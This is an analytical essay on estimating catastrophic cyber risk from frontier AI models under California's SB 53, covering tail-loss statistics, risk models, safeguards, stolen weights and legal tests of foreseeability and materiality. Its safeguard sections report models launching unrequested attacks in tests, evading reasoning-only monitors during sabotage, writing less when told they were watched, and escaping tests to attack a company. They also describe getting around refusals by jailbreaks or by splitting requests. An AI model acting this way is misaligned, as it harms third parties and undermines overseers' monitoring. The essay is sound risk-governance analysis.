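where α is the tail exponent. The smaller α is, the more slowly the probability falls as the loss gets larger. If α is between 1 and 2, the distribution has a finite average but an infinite variance. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite too.

Studies of real losses have found very low exponents. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) estimated an exponent of 0.7, give or take 0.1, for the number of personal identities lost per incident. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about monetary losses from 2008 to 2020, calling them "of the infinite mean type". In practice, this means that the average of past losses never stabilizes, because one new attack can outweigh all the earlier ones, even though the loss from any attack is limited by how much there is to destroy.

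Small differences in α have a large effect on t. Suppose, as an invented example, that every successful serious attack costs at least $10 million and that losses above that follow a power law. Then

t = ($10 million / $1 billion)^α = 0.01^α

One attack in 1,000 passes $1 billion if α is 1.5, one in 100 if α is 1, and one in 25 if α is 0.7.

Nobody can estimate α precisely from a few large losses. The usual method, the Hill estimator, has a standard error of about α/√k, where k is the number of losses in the tail. With 20 losses and an estimated α of 1.2, the 95% interval for α runs from about 0.67 to 1.73, which puts t between 1 in 22 and 1 in 2,800. With 80 losses, t would still range from about 1 in 75 to 1 in 840.

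A record without disasters doesn't help much either. Being 95% confident that t is below 1 in 1,000 would require about 3,000 comparable successful attacks, none of which cost more than $1 billion. Even a good estimate from past attacks might not apply to AI-assisted ones if AI leads attackers to choose different targets or lets more of them write malware that spreads.

### SaferAI's model of cyber misuse

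A few research groups have tried to calculate how much harm a given capability would add. The most detailed attempt comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, they calculated

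expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The first two factors together are N. The researchers divided each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard list of 14 things attackers try to do, such as gaining initial access or moving between machines. They assumed that an attack must succeed at each stage they included, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of succeeding at each stage, given success at the one before.

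They first estimated each factor for a world in which attackers get negligible help from AI. Then they asked how that factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For example, an expert might have to estimate how many more criminals would attempt ransomware attacks if they had a model that could solve a certain BountyBench task.

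Nine cybersecurity experts answered these questions for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their answers and estimated again. The scenario had ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, so each expert had to consider about 50 combinations. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts with different backgrounds.

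Finally, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs. In each run, they picked one expert, drew a value for every factor from that expert's range and multiplied the values. The results form a distribution of possible losses.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased expected losses, and an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks increased them further. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across all the scenarios. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI reduced the expected loss. The researchers attributed this partly to the simulated experts' judgment that AI would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to their ranges being narrower than those in the baseline estimates.

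One finding is that AI greatly increased the number of successful ransomware attacks on small businesses but only modestly increased the number on large ones. If that is right, p and N could rise while t fell, because a larger share of the successes would be against companies too small to lose $1 billion.

The estimates are very uncertain. For the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in losses than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups mostly agreed about probabilities, with an average difference of less than 6%, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. The average loss implied by the human experts' answers was also above the middle half of the simulated outcomes, which suggests that a few extreme outcomes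 raised the average.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model, and they do not model how defenders would respond. They convert all harm to dollars, so their results cannot be used to estimate the chance of 50 casualties. They also asked experts about average damage, although they acknowledge that rare disasters may account for much of the expected harm and that people find these hard to estimate. They suggest that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount, which SB 53 calls for but their risk model was not built to estimate.

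Another weakness is the reliance on two cyber benchmarks. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* on the forum LessWrong, a member of the SaferAI team called this probably the main limitation of the approach and said the team was working on adding cyber ranges and incident data. The team member was replying to a critic who thought it would probably be better to ask experts directly about the final outcome. Asking directly would avoid errors that build up over many factors, but would make it harder to see why two experts disagreed.

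### Two successors from 2026

Anterola and colleagues applied SaferAI's approach to the thresholds that AI companies set for their models, and compared the results with SB 53's $1 billion threshold. Their main evidence of capability came from AISI's range The Last Ones. By their central figures, $1 billion is about 1.5% of the extra annual harm that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would cause, which implies a total of roughly $67 billion a year.

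The result depends heavily on a baseline from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, 2026), a GovAI report that estimates annual cybercrime damage at about $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Because the extra harm scales with the baseline, that interval alone would put the $67 billion result anywhere from $13 billion to $133 billion. Anterola and colleagues chose the other inputs themselves and describe them as illustrative.

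The $67 billion figure would not establish a catastrophic risk even if it were exactly right, because it is a yearly total and SB 53's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. Their main calculation also holds the damage per successful attack constant, so it cannot show whether AI makes very large attacks more likely.

GovAI's worm report, which John Halstead and Luca Righetti published in July 2026, comes closer to the legal question because it concerns the chance of one very costly event. They studied malware that spreads by itself and destroys or locks data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. They concluded that the main obstacle to such an attack is the need for what they call an elite exploit. Such an exploit must spread without any action by a user, give the attacker a high level of control over remote machines and work against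 widely used software.

Halstead and Righetti surveyed a small group of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters. The group's median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high if AI made elite exploits widely available. Its median estimate of total annual damage from worms was two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti stress that these figures are uncertain because they come from a pilot survey and fragmentary evidence. The tripling is also hard to interpret without the starting probability, because a rise from 1% to 3% would have very different implications under SB 53 than a rise from 10% to 30%.

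By testing for the capability the report identifies, a developer could learn something about t as well as p. OpenAI's evidence for rating GPT-6 Astra Critical does not clearly show that capability. The browser attack would usually need a user to open something, and the operating system attack started from an ordinary user's access, so neither alone would let malware spread across the internet unaided. A developer that tested specifically for elite exploits could better judge whether its model makes another NotPetya more likely.

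### A worked estimate

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that without a new model, attackers make 200 serious attempts a year and 5% succeed. With the model, they make 400 attempts and 10% succeed.

successes without the model = 200 × 0.05 = 10

successes with the model = 400 × 0.10 = 40

The model adds 30 successful attacks a year. If 1 in 1,000 causes more than $1 billion in qualifying damage, and the model carries out a third of the attacks without meaningful human oversight, as SB 53's cyber clause requires, then

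added incidents per year = 30 × 0.001 × 1/3 = 0.01

That is one every 100 years on average, or about a 1% chance in any year. If t is 1 in 100 instead, the rate is 0.1 a year, or one every ten years, even though the model's capabilities are the same. Both figures assume that the developer has no safeguards; safeguards would lower them.

The example also assumes that the model does not change t. Suppose it lets attackers reach larger targets, so that t doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 for attacks that use it. The added rate becomes

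(40 × 0.002 − 10 × 0.001) × 1/3 ≈ 0.023

which is more than twice the original figure. If the model mainly helped criminals attack small businesses, as SaferAI's results suggest, the rate could instead fall below 0.01.

A capability level helps with some of these inputs much more than with others.

| Input | Value in the example | What a capability level contributes | What else a developer needs |
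|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts (N) | 200, rising to 400 | A little, because automation makes more attempts possible | The number of attackers, their aims and their access to the model |
| Chance of success (p) | 5%, rising to 10% | A lot, although most tests have no active defenders | Results against defended networks |
| Chance of damage above $1 billion (t) | 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100 | Very little, unless the tests cover malware that spreads by itself | Past losses, shared suppliers and recovery times |
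| Share without human oversight | One third | Some, if the level requires the model to work alone | How people use the model in practice |

The input about which a capability level says least is also the most uncertain. Suppose the developer thinks its estimate of N could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, p by a factor of 2, the share without oversight by a factor of 2, and t by a factor of 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, apply these factors directly to the added rate of 0.01. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms:

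√((ln 3)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 10)²) ≈ 2.73

and e^2.73 ≈ 15. The added rate could therefore be anywhere from about 0.0007 to 0.15 a year. If the developer then measured p perfectly, the overall factor would fall only from 15 to 14. If it learned t perfectly instead, the factor would fall to about 4. With these numbers, studying how quickly hospitals and factories recover, and which suppliers they share, would do more to answer SB 53's question than another hacking benchmark.

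## How safeguards and rival models change the risk

The estimate of 0.01 to 0.1 added incidents a year assumes that attackers can use the new model without restriction. But developers monitor for misuse, limit who can use the strongest abilities and train their models to refuse harmful requests. A capability level describes a model before these safeguards apply, so it may greatly overstate the risk from the model customers get. It may also overstate the added risk if attackers can already use an equally capable model from another company.

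### Inherent or residual risk in SB 53

SB 53's wording gives some support to both readings of "risk". The case for residual risk rests mainly on the definition, which concerns the chance that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model "will materially contribute" to the harm. A deployment includes its account checks, filters and monitoring. If these reliably keep attackers from getting help, the deployment probably will not materially contribute to the harm. SB 53 also has a separate reporting duty for catastrophic risk from internal use, which is easier to explain if a model's risk can vary with how the developer uses it.

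The case for inherent risk rests on the duty to publish a framework. A large developer must describe its thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and explain whether and how it mitigates such risks. If a risk counted as catastrophic only when it survived every safeguard, the developer would be explaining how it mitigates a risk that no longer exists. The word "storage" also weakly supports this reading. A stored model has no users, so refusals and account bans don't make it safer, although good security does.

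A developer can satisfy both the thresholds and the definition by using two measures of risk. Inherent risk, the risk before safeguards, fits the thresholds better, so the developer can use it to decide which models need close attention. It can then describe the result in terms of residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, which fits the definition better.

The developer should also report both the inherent risk, without safeguards, and the residual risk, with them. If it reported only the residual risk, nobody outside the company could tell a weak model from a dangerous model with strong safeguards. The difference matters because a published jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, could move the risk back toward the inherent figure within hours. If it reported only the inherent risk, a model kept under strict access controls would look as dangerous as one that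 anybody can download. Reporting both would also lower the chance of breaking SB 53's ban on misleading statements, since "this model poses no catastrophic risk" could be true with safeguards and false without them.

### How developers decide that the remaining risk is acceptable

Google assesses inherent and residual risk in separate steps. If testing shows that a model has reached the cyber CCL, staff develop safeguards, try to defeat them and estimate the risk that remains. They may consider:

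- how well the safeguards work, including refusal rates and resistance to jailbreaks;
- how widely Google will release the model;
- what other public models can do, and how well their developers protect them;
- how often people have attempted similar misuse, and how much harm it did.

Most of these fit into the formula for expected incidents. Effective safeguards lower N or p, a small release lowers N, and past misuse is evidence about N and t. But Google does not multiply them together or publish a figure for acceptable risk. It will release the model if the evidence suggests that the increase in the likelihood of harm "has been reduced to an acceptable level".

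When a model reaches a CCL, staff must also write a safety case, which Google defines as an "assessable argument" that the risk is now acceptable. A reviewer can challenge each step of that argument, but a safety case does not establish how much risk is acceptable. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis, and it wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation".

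OpenAI's process has a similar structure. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI lists the ways in which a deployment could lead to severe harm, matches each with safeguards, and sets a measure and a target for how well each safeguard must work. Its staff put the results and an assessment of residual risk into a Safeguards Report. To conclude that malicious users pose little enough risk, the company has to support at least one of these claims for every plausible known route to severe harm:

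- users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model;
- monitoring would stop them before the harm became unacceptable;
- the people with access would not use the model that way.

In 2025, OpenAI stopped judging safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now calls "flawed". A low score may show only that the model refused the test questions as written. Its framework suggests alternatives that are closer to what a real attacker would face, including how many resources testers need to break a safeguard, how many accounts they can create undetected, and how long the company takes to fix a known jailbreak.

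OpenAI also applies safety margins under the Frontier Governance Framework, such as the precautionary designation, which allows for error about capability. A margin for safeguards that work less well in use than in testing would be equally useful, but the framework does not specify the size of either margin. It does require staff to record the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, which could include a new jailbreak.

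OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this standard "super vague" because it would be a sensible requirement at any capability level. The criticism is fair, because although the framework is fairly specific about what evidence to collect, two reviewers could agree on all of it and still disagree about whether it was sufficient.

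### Astra's refusals

OpenAI reported on September 1, 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a drop of 79%. This is a large improvement, but Astra's safeguards would not necessarily prevent 91.5% of attacks, or 79% more than Sol's.

One reason is that attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be

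1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 83%

An attacker who tries 20 times against GPT-5.6 Sol would have an almost 100% chance of succeeding at least once. The improvement is 79% for a single request but only about 17% over 20 tries. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one trick may resist similar ones, and OpenAI may ban the account before the twentieth try. But a jailbreak that works can also be reused, so one success may lead to many more.

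OpenAI also ran a stricter test in which an automated attacker adapts to the model's answers over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, against attackers that OpenAI had not used in training.

The choice of prompts also affects the comparison. OpenAI explains in the system card that attacker models wrote the prompts for its fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier GPT models, so low scores for those models were expected. If the 91.5% and 59% come from the same kind of test, the gap between them partly reflects how OpenAI chose the prompts. OpenAI also warns that the older models' results do not represent ordinary traffic.

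An attacker may not need a jailbreak. OpenAI notes that a user can combine individually permissible steps, across several sessions or accounts, into a harmful operation. A model might answer a question about a network protocol, debug a script and explain an error message for someone who is breaking into a hospital's systems, and none of these requests would lower its refusal rate.

Some of these problems make the 91.5% too high as a measure of attacks prevented. In one respect it is too low, because OpenAI tested the model alone, without the classifiers that scan for misuse in the released product, and an attacker has to get past those as well. The most informative figure would be the time and money a skilled team needs to complete a whole attack using the model with all its safeguards in place, compared with what it needs without the model.

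### Astra's access limits and monitoring

OpenAI initially restricted advanced cybersecurity work with Astra to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, the model refuses a wider range of requests, including most that could serve either attack or defense.

These limits probably reduce N more reliably than refusals do, because most criminals never get access to the least restricted version. But much of the risk then depends on which users are trusted. With Daybreak Blue access, Astra completed every task in OpenAI's test of finding, analyzing and fixing flaws. An attacker who steals a trusted user's account could therefore gain much of the capability that led OpenAI to rate the model Critical. OpenAI includes compromised accounts in its threat model.

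OpenAI's monitoring is meant to catch Astra when it exceeds its instructions. Whenever a customer's copy of Astra uses tools, OpenAI uses classifiers to check the model's written reasoning and actions, and to stop activity that looks unauthorized. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex, it may ask the user to review the action. That could stop a model that is acting against its user's wishes, but a malicious user would approve the action, so OpenAI also needs its separate misuse safeguards.

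Several results suggest that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to misbehave in ways that safeguards would need to stop. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark involved in the Hugging Face attack, and planted a second target in the surrounding test equipment. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol.

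In AISI's supply-chain simulations, however, Astra completed unrequested attacks far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's greater skill may explain part of the increase, since completing an attack takes ability as well as willingness to start one. Still, the result shows why finding no attacks on one kind of planted target is weak evidence about other situations. OpenAI added a similar caution to the system card on September 9.

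Monitoring has also become harder. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage secretly, the model often evaded monitors that could read only its reasoning. A sensitive monitor that could also see its actions caught nearly everything. OpenAI's production system was less reliable, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering the highest-priority alert, which pages the security team. In another test, merely telling Astra that its reasoning was being monitored led it to write less, and the reasoning-only monitor missed more of its attacks.

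These tests mostly show what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI's monitors look at actions. Monitoring is therefore a useful safeguard, but a developer should not treat it as an independent layer that works equally well whatever the model does.

### What OpenAI's sufficiency claim covers

OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release under our Preparedness Framework". The framework's threshold for severe harm is far higher than SB 53's thresholds, so this conclusion could be correct even if there were still a substantial chance of an attack that costs $2 billion.

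The system card's threat model comes closer to SB 53's scale. OpenAI lists three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that lets malware spread through widely used software, disruption of industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international financial systems "with multibillion-dollar consequences". Losses in the financial scenario could exceed $1 billion and still fall far short of what the Preparedness Framework defines as severe harm. For each scenario, staff assess whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that an attack requires. This assessment of uplift does not estimate the probability that a loss above $1 billion will occur despite the safeguards.

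A statement about the smaller scale need not appear in a system card. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI records its risk assessments in a model report, which it treats as the transparency report that SB 53 requires, and also publishes details in system cards. To know whether OpenAI considers Astra a catastrophic risk under SB 53, a reader would need a conclusion that uses the law's numerical thresholds, which the sentence about severe harm does not provide.

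It is also unclear what "sufficiently" requires at Critical. The Preparedness Framework's examples of adequate safeguards are for High. At Critical, OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Its September 1 announcement sets out two aims: to "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra's critical abilities, and to "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model itself. These aims specify which dangers the safeguards must address, but not how many failures OpenAI would tolerate.

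### Internal use and stolen weights

Refusals, account checks and bans are designed to limit misuse by customers. They do much less about a model that causes harm inside the company, or about someone who steals its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers both cases because it includes development, storage and use.

The Hugging Face attack shows how large this gap can be. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, but they evidently did not protect the internal evaluation where it began. Before the attack, OpenAI monitored its highest-risk internal work but not every training run or test in which a model used tools.

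OpenAI has since tightened its internal controls by isolating risky work from the internet more strictly and monitoring all use of Astra with tools. When the system detects something suspicious, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The whole response could take an hour. AISI's fastest complete attack on its Zero Energy range took more than five hours, so this would often be soon enough if the monitor detected the attack near its start. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

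Astra also had to pass alignment tests before OpenAI gave more employees access to it. These steps address the risk that a model acts without permission. Deliberate misuse by an employee is a separate risk, and the Frontier Governance Framework covers internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks that arise from getting around oversight.

Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external releases. For now, it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against insiders. It separately assesses high-risk internal uses if a model is stealthy enough to undermine human control, but reaching the cyber CCL does not trigger that assessment.

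If attackers steal the weights, they can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor them or close their accounts. They can also train the model further to remove its refusals. The residual risk then rises to roughly the level of the inherent risk, at least from whoever has the copy.

For models at the cyber CCL, Google recommends a security level designed to withstand insiders and well-resourced criminals. It does not recommend the higher levels that it associates with more dangerous research abilities, even though it acknowledges that well-resourced states might want such a model. It reasons that defenders could adapt after a theft and that more security would slow innovation. Both points are reasonable, but Google is still accepting some risk of theft by the attackers who could do the most with a stolen model. OpenAI has encrypted its saved copies of Astra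 and restricted access to them, but it has not published an estimate of how likely theft remains.

### When a rival's model is just as capable

Google argues that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the danger from other companies' models.

The best defense of this argument is that a decision should be judged by what it changes. Suppose a criminal group can already rent a rival's model that does everything Astra does. If OpenAI withholds Astra, the group uses the rival's model, the hospital still loses its computers, and defenders have one fewer tool. A release that makes no attack more likely or more damaging seems unlikely to count as a material contribution.

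SB 53's test is whether this developer's model materially contributes to the harm, without comparing it with the alternatives. The strongest reason to leave the comparison out is that every developer could use it to discount its own contribution. If two equally capable models together led to 30 extra successful attacks a year, and attackers would switch if either disappeared, removing one model would prevent no attacks. Each company could then truthfully put its marginal contribution at zero, even though the two models together account for all 30.

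The exclusion for publicly accessible information supports this reading. If a developer cannot use that exclusion to excuse a dangerous answer by pointing to a rival's chatbot, it would be odd to let the developer excuse a dangerous attack that way.

The argument also fails when a model attacks someone without being told to. If Astra escaped from a test and broke into a company, it would not matter that a rival's model could have done the same, because no attacker was choosing between them. SB 53's cyber clause concerns attacks without meaningful human oversight, so this exception applies to much of what the clause covers. The argument works best for an attacker who picks a model, gives it a target and leaves it alone.

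Even then, a developer would need evidence that attackers can easily switch. The rival might be more expensive, worse at the particular attack or quicker to ban criminals. It might also improve its safeguards next month, while the first developer's safeguards stayed weakened.

OpenAI has a rule that accounts for some of these objections. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it rigorously confirms the facts and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other company. Google's framework uses the argument without such conditions.

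Marginal risk is a sensible basis for deciding whether to release a model, but a much weaker one for leaving the model out of a catastrophic risk assessment under SB 53. The law has no general ban on releasing dangerous models, so a developer can report its model's own contribution to the risk without having to withhold the model. It can then explain why it thinks the release makes little difference.

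### The worked estimate after safeguards

In the worked estimate, the new model adds 30 successful attacks a year. Suppose the developer's safeguards stop 90% of them, leaving 3. With a 1 in 1,000 chance that a success causes more than $1 billion in qualifying damage, and a third of the attacks lacking meaningful human oversight,

added incidents per year = 3 × 0.001 × 1/3 = 0.001

These safeguards reduce the rate of such damage from once every 100 years to once every 1,000. If the chance of such damage is instead 1 in 100, the rate falls from once every 10 years to once every 100. A model with these safeguards and the higher chance of damage is therefore as dangerous as an unprotected model with the lower chance. Whether either rate is material is a legal question.

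The 90% figure is invented, and its closeness to Astra's refusal rate is a coincidence. It is the share of successful attacks that safeguards prevent. As the example of 20 attempts shows, a model that refuses about 90% of requests might prevent a much smaller share. The calculation also assumes that safeguards work equally well against every kind of attacker, but they may mostly stop amateurs, who were unlikely to cause a billion dollars of damage anyway. If safeguards stopped 90% of all the added attacks but only half of the very costly ones, the rate would fall from 0.01 to 0.005 instead of 0.001.

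When attackers can turn to rival models, a developer's safeguards reduce the total risk by less than they reduce the developer's own contribution. If half of the 27 blocked attacks succeed with another company's model, there are still 16.5 added attacks a year, which gives a rate of 0.0055. Only 0.001 of that comes from the first developer's model. Its safeguards have reduced its own contribution by 90% and the total by 45%.

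Theft can be added in the same way. If the weights are stolen, assume that the rate returns to the unprotected figure for the whole year. With a 5% chance of theft,

added incidents per year = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00145

| | Tail probability 1 in 1,000 | Tail probability 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Safeguards stop 90% of added attacks | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| The same safeguards, with a 5% chance of theft | 0.00145 | 0.0145 |

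This probably overstates the effect if one group steals the model and keeps it to itself, but it is more realistic if the weights leak to everyone. As safeguards on customers' use improve, theft accounts for a larger share of the remaining risk. If safeguards stopped 99% of the added attacks, the rate without theft would be 0.0001, but a 5% chance of theft would raise it to about 0.0006. More than four-fifths of the remaining risk would then come from stolen weights, so refusing more harmful requests would barely change the total.

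## When a risk is foreseeable and material

With safeguards, the worked estimate is 0.001 or 0.01 added billion-dollar incidents a year, depending on how often a successful attack becomes that costly. SB 53 covers such a risk only if it is "foreseeable and material". AGORA's copy of the text defines twelve terms, but not "foreseeable" or "material".

As of early December 2026, no court or state agency appears to have interpreted "foreseeable" and "material", and SB 53 does not assign anyone to do so. The Office of Emergency Services can decide which federal reporting rules can substitute for California's, and the Department of Technology can recommend changes to three other definitions. New York may issue the first official interpretation, because its law uses the same definition and its new office can make rules.

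California's lawsuit against OpenAI probably won't settle when a risk is foreseeable and material under SB 53. The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", but as the press has described them, its nuisance and unfair-competition claims don't depend on SB 53's definition. No court has ruled on the allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). In announcing its subpoena of OpenAI, the state said that developers must ensure their models do not "perpetrate or enable cyberattacks", but it did not mention SB 53 (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

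A developer therefore has to look to other areas of law. The cases and rules below, on negligence, securities, workplace safety and evidence, are only analogies, since none concerns AI or binds a court interpreting SB 53. But the legislature gave a hint when it used the vocabulary of negligence law, finding that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks". It also told courts to interpret the Act liberally to achieve its purposes, which favors the broader reading in a close case.

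### Two readings of "foreseeable"

The broader reading comes from the California Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Co.* A Ralphs truck driver had stopped beside a freeway for a snack, and a pickup truck left the road and hit his trailer, killing the pickup's driver. In deciding whether Ralphs owed other motorists a duty of care, the court asked whether stopping beside a freeway could foreseeably lead to that general kind of collision, rather than whether anyone could have predicted this particular crash. It concluded that such a collision was foreseeable.

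A Critical model meets this test easily, since OpenAI's own framework identifies hacking military or industrial systems as the danger. A High model meets it if it was rated High because it can automate whole operations. If the model only finds flaws for people to exploit, the foreseeable harm falls mostly outside SB 53's cyber clause.

Negligence law normally requires only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not its extent, so a careless driver pays for a pedestrian's whole injury even if it is unusually severe. SB 53 instead includes the extent in its definition of catastrophic risk, so a developer has to be able to foresee more than $1 billion in damage. After NotPetya and the Change Healthcare attack, it is hard to claim that nobody could have imagined losses on that scale.

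The stricter reading comes from *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993). A man raped a woman at the shop where she worked, and she sued the shopping center for not hiring security guards. The California Supreme Court held that the center owed her that protection only if violent crime there was highly foreseeable. It added that a victim could rarely, if ever, prove this without similar earlier incidents on the premises. The court did not consider earlier purse snatchings and bank robberies similar enough to the rape.

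Under this test, foreseeability depends on whether there have been similar incidents, and hardly at all on a model's capability level. In the Hugging Face attack, AI agents attacked the company without being told to, but the losses were modest. NotPetya cost billions, but no AI model was involved. If a similar incident must combine unsupervised AI with harm as large as the statute requires, neither attack qualifies, and the risk from a High or Critical model is not foreseeable.

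If similar conduct is enough, many more incidents could count. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). IBTimes UK cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Even so, a High model with a history of break-ins could meet this version of the test while a new Critical model with no history would not.

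*Ann M.* is the weaker analogy for SB 53. It concerns crimes by a third party, and there is no third party when a model escapes from a test and attacks a company. The analogy is closer when a criminal gives a model a target and lets it act on its own. The court also required a high degree of foreseeability because guards are expensive, and accepted that less may be enough when a precaution is simple. Most of SB 53's duties are to assess risks and report on them, which costs much less than guarding a shopping center.

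The strict test would also leave the first billion-dollar attack by an unsupervised model outside the law, because nothing like it would have happened before. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill that preceded SB 53, in 2024, he wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. A veto message about another bill is weak evidence of what legislators meant in SB 53, but it supports the same reading as the Act's own wording, which requires a risk rather than a past harm.

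### Three readings of "material"

SB 53 also forbids "materially false or misleading" statements, a phrase familiar from securities law. The leading securities case on uncertain events is the US Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*. Basic had publicly denied that it was in merger talks when it was. Since the merger might have fallen through, the Court had to decide when a possible event matters to investors. It held that materiality depends on both the probability of the event and its magnitude, so an unlikely merger could be material if it would transform the company. The Court rejected a rule that merger talks become material only once the companies agree in principle.

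Applied to SB 53, this approach starts with

expected loss per year = incidents per year × average loss per incident

Every incident in the worked estimate costs more than $1 billion, so the expected loss is at least $1 million a year at an annual rate of 0.001 and at least $10 million at 0.01. If losses follow a power law with a tail exponent of 1.2, the average loss is 1.2 / (1.2 − 1) = 6 times the $1 billion minimum, and the expected annual losses rise to $6 million and $60 million.

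In *Basic*, the Court judged importance by what would matter to a reasonable investor. The closest equivalent for SB 53 is probably a member of the public or a state official who has to prepare for emergencies. An official would almost certainly want to know about a 1% yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack, so that risk is material on this reading. A 0.1% yearly chance is harder to judge, but I expect most officials would want to know about that too.

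Uncertainty about the rate of harm strengthens the case that a risk is material, so a developer can't call a risk immaterial just because it knows little about it. In the worked estimate, the central rate is 0.01, and the error factors give a range from about 0.0007 to 0.15. If that is a 95% range and the errors are multiplicative (a lognormal distribution), the average rate is about 0.026, more than twice the central figure, because the true rate could be much further above that figure than below it.

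SB 53's thresholds set only a minimum magnitude, so weighing magnitude still distinguishes a risk of $1 billion in damage from a risk of $200 billion. This responds to the objection that the thresholds already account for magnitude, and that weighing it again would make almost any probability material.

A fixed probability floor would be easier to apply. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces, four justices of the US Supreme Court wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying clearly would not be "significant", but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. Both rates in the worked estimate would meet a floor of 1 in 1,000 a year, but only the rate of 0.01 would meet a floor of 1 in 100.

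The benzene example concerns the danger to one exposed person, not the yearly chance of a disaster, so its numbers do not transfer directly. SB 53 also gives no period over which to measure the risk. At 0.001 a year, the chance of at least one incident reaches 1% after about ten years, longer than most models stay in use. More fundamentally, legislators set numerical thresholds for casualties and damage but not for probability, so a court would have little basis for inventing one. The range from 0.0007 to 0.15 spans both floors, so a developer often could not tell whether its risk exceeded them.

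On the least demanding reading, any risk that is more than trivial is material. Under California's standard jury instruction on causation, a substantial factor in causing harm must be "more than a remote or trivial factor". A rate of 0.01 incidents a year meets that standard. A rate of 0.001 probably does too, although a developer could argue that one incident in 1,000 years is remote.

SB 53's whistleblower protections give this reading some support, because they cover employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. If every catastrophic risk had to be substantial, the word "substantial" would add little, so "material" may mean something less. But under this reading nearly every frontier model might pose a material risk, and officials could not tell which ones deserved their attention.

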